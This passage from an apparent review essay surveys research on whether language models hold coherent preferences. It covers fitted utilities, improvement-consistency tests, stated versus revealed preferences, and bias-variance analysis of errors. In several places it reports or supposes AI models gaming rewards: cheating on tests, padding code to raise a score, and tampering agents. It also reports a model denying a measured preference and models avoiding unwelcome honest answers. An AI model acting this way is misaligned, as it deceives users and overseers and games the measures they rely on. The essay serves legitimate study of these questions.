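Miller also warns that evolution needed vast numbers of failures to get animals' motives right, and that people won't have as many attempts with AI. Byrnes replies that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, even the easy ones, so its failures don't show how hard it would be for an engineer to get an AI's motives right.

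### Utility functions fitted to language models

Arguments about training can't show what goals current models have, so researchers have begun to measure their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Each utility has a mean and a variance, because models don't always give the same answer:

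chance of choosing x over y = Φ((mean of x − mean of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Here Φ turns the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve. In an invented example, x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32. The result is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

In more capable models, these utilities predicted choices better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

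The researchers also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, N. If the curve is ln N for the United States and ln N + 2.3 for Japan, then ten American lives are worth one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model may deny this preference when asked directly.

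These utilities describe a model's choices from the outside. To look for a value that the network computes when it chooses, Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict the utilities from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The networks therefore contain information about their preferences, but they may not use it in that form when they choose. Researchers could test this by altering the activity that a probe uses and checking whether the choice changes as predicted.

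When a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average out the bias towards one letter, which makes the utilities fit the model's choices better. But a model that can't rank the two outcomes might also pick by letter. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, as Elliott Thornley suggests, could distinguish this from indifference, since an indifferent model should choose the improved outcome.

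### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how a model's preferences change when an option improves. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They compared each original and its six variants with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are consistent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same.

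On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series passed across 16 model versions and settings. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, so that it worked through the question before answering. Yet when the models chose directly between versions of the same option, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. A model could therefore prefer an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

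The test is strict because a series fails if it contains even one small dip. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a chance of only about 8 per cent per step would produce the average result. On average, a curve that moved steadily in one direction still accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in how often the versions won. The models seem to have a rough scale with many local contradictions.

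More capable models did not consistently do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the series without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. Reasoning raised the scores of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, each answer reflects one of several conflicting views in that text.

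Some inconsistency may be unrelated to a model's own preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a described person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function reproduced the models' answers.

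### From stated preferences to work

A fitted utility would be better evidence of a goal if it predicted what a model does when nobody asks about its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated Mazeika's method on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

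AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts without being told which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance.

The models could have done better work. When the instructions urged the models to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. When the instructions named a harmful outcome, the work was worse than when they named no sponsor, and it won only 40.5 per cent of those comparisons. Naming a high-ranked outcome didn't improve the work compared with naming no outcome, though one might argue that even a low-ranked outcome, such as saving lives in a less favoured country, is worth working for.

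These results are evidence against a single value at decision time controlling both what a model says it prefers and how well it works. They fit a model with several separate tendencies, such as following instructions and avoiding helping with harm. Preferences may still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

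In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. They wanted the choices to have consequences, because earlier comparisons of stated and revealed preferences, such as *Alignment Revisited* (2025), had used imagined situations.

The models chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The researchers put this effect at 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

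More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation may partly reflect some models' habit of choosing an option by its position, first or second. Without the six models in which this habit was strongest, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For tasks from paid occupations, the correlation among the 13 models without a strong habit was −0.25, which could be due to chance.

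Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because cycles are inconsistent whatever causes them. This is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model. But a habit of picking the first option doesn't show which tasks a model prefers, so the remaining trend is weaker evidence that capable models have better-ordered goals. Wang and colleagues also report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

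### Steady and scattered errors

A model's mistakes might also reveal its goals. If it steadily pursued a wrong goal, it might make the same mistake each time, while a model without a stable goal might fail in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. The researchers call the variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*. Suppose a model scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. A model that always fails has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that fails half the time has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5.

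Researchers gave three models from 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. They also tested Qwen3 models of several sizes. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

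Comparing models of different ability by this measure can mislead. If a model fails a single test with probability e, its squared bias is e² and its variance is e(1 − e), so its incoherence is 1 − e. A model that fails 60 per cent of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.4, while a better one that fails 10 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, because it fails less. This exact formula doesn't apply to the multiple-choice results, which use a different measure. The finding about length is more secure. For each question, the researchers compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones, and the longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent.

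The consistency of a model's errors doesn't prove whether it has a goal. A model whose goal is always to finish as soon as possible might skip a different part of the work each time, which would make its errors scattered. A model that always gets the same date wrong makes a consistent error without pursuing anything. Measuring consistency describes the model's results but can't identify what the model compared when it chose.

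In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues knew the goal in advance. They trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they apparently learned where to go before they could get there reliably. An agent can therefore have a single goal and still pursue it erratically.

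Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards for their tasks fairly closely matched what developers wanted. If a reward were badly wrong, they would expect consistent errors to dominate as models became more capable. Their results are therefore poor evidence about what a model learns from a faulty reward.

### Testing whether a model pursues its score

A model that cheats on a test may have made the score its goal, or it may just have a habit of cheating if similar cheating earned rewards during training. Developers could better distinguish the two by changing how the score works, as the experimenter in the rat example changed the value of a food, and seeing what the model does before any new reward can train it.

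Researchers could test whether a model pursues the score used to train it when deciding what to do. Suppose a model has learned to write programs that pass tests. The researchers tell it that its score will now depend only on the number of comments in the code, while the user wants short code that works. A model that pursues the score should fill the program with comments, but one that wants to help the user, or just has good programming habits, should not. The researchers would have to present the scoring rule as information, because a model might otherwise treat it as an instruction.

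Wang and colleagues' results are only weak evidence on this question. They point out that the models avoided tedious work even though training often rewards it. But the models' choices in the experiment didn't affect any score, so even a model that cared only about its score would have had no reason to choose the tedious task.

The tampering agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* had a reward to pursue but never learned the behaviour that would have earned them the most. Turner would expect this of agents that don't aim at reward, but it is also consistent with agents that want the highest total reward and haven't found out how to get it. A language model might find out without trial and error, by reading how its score works.
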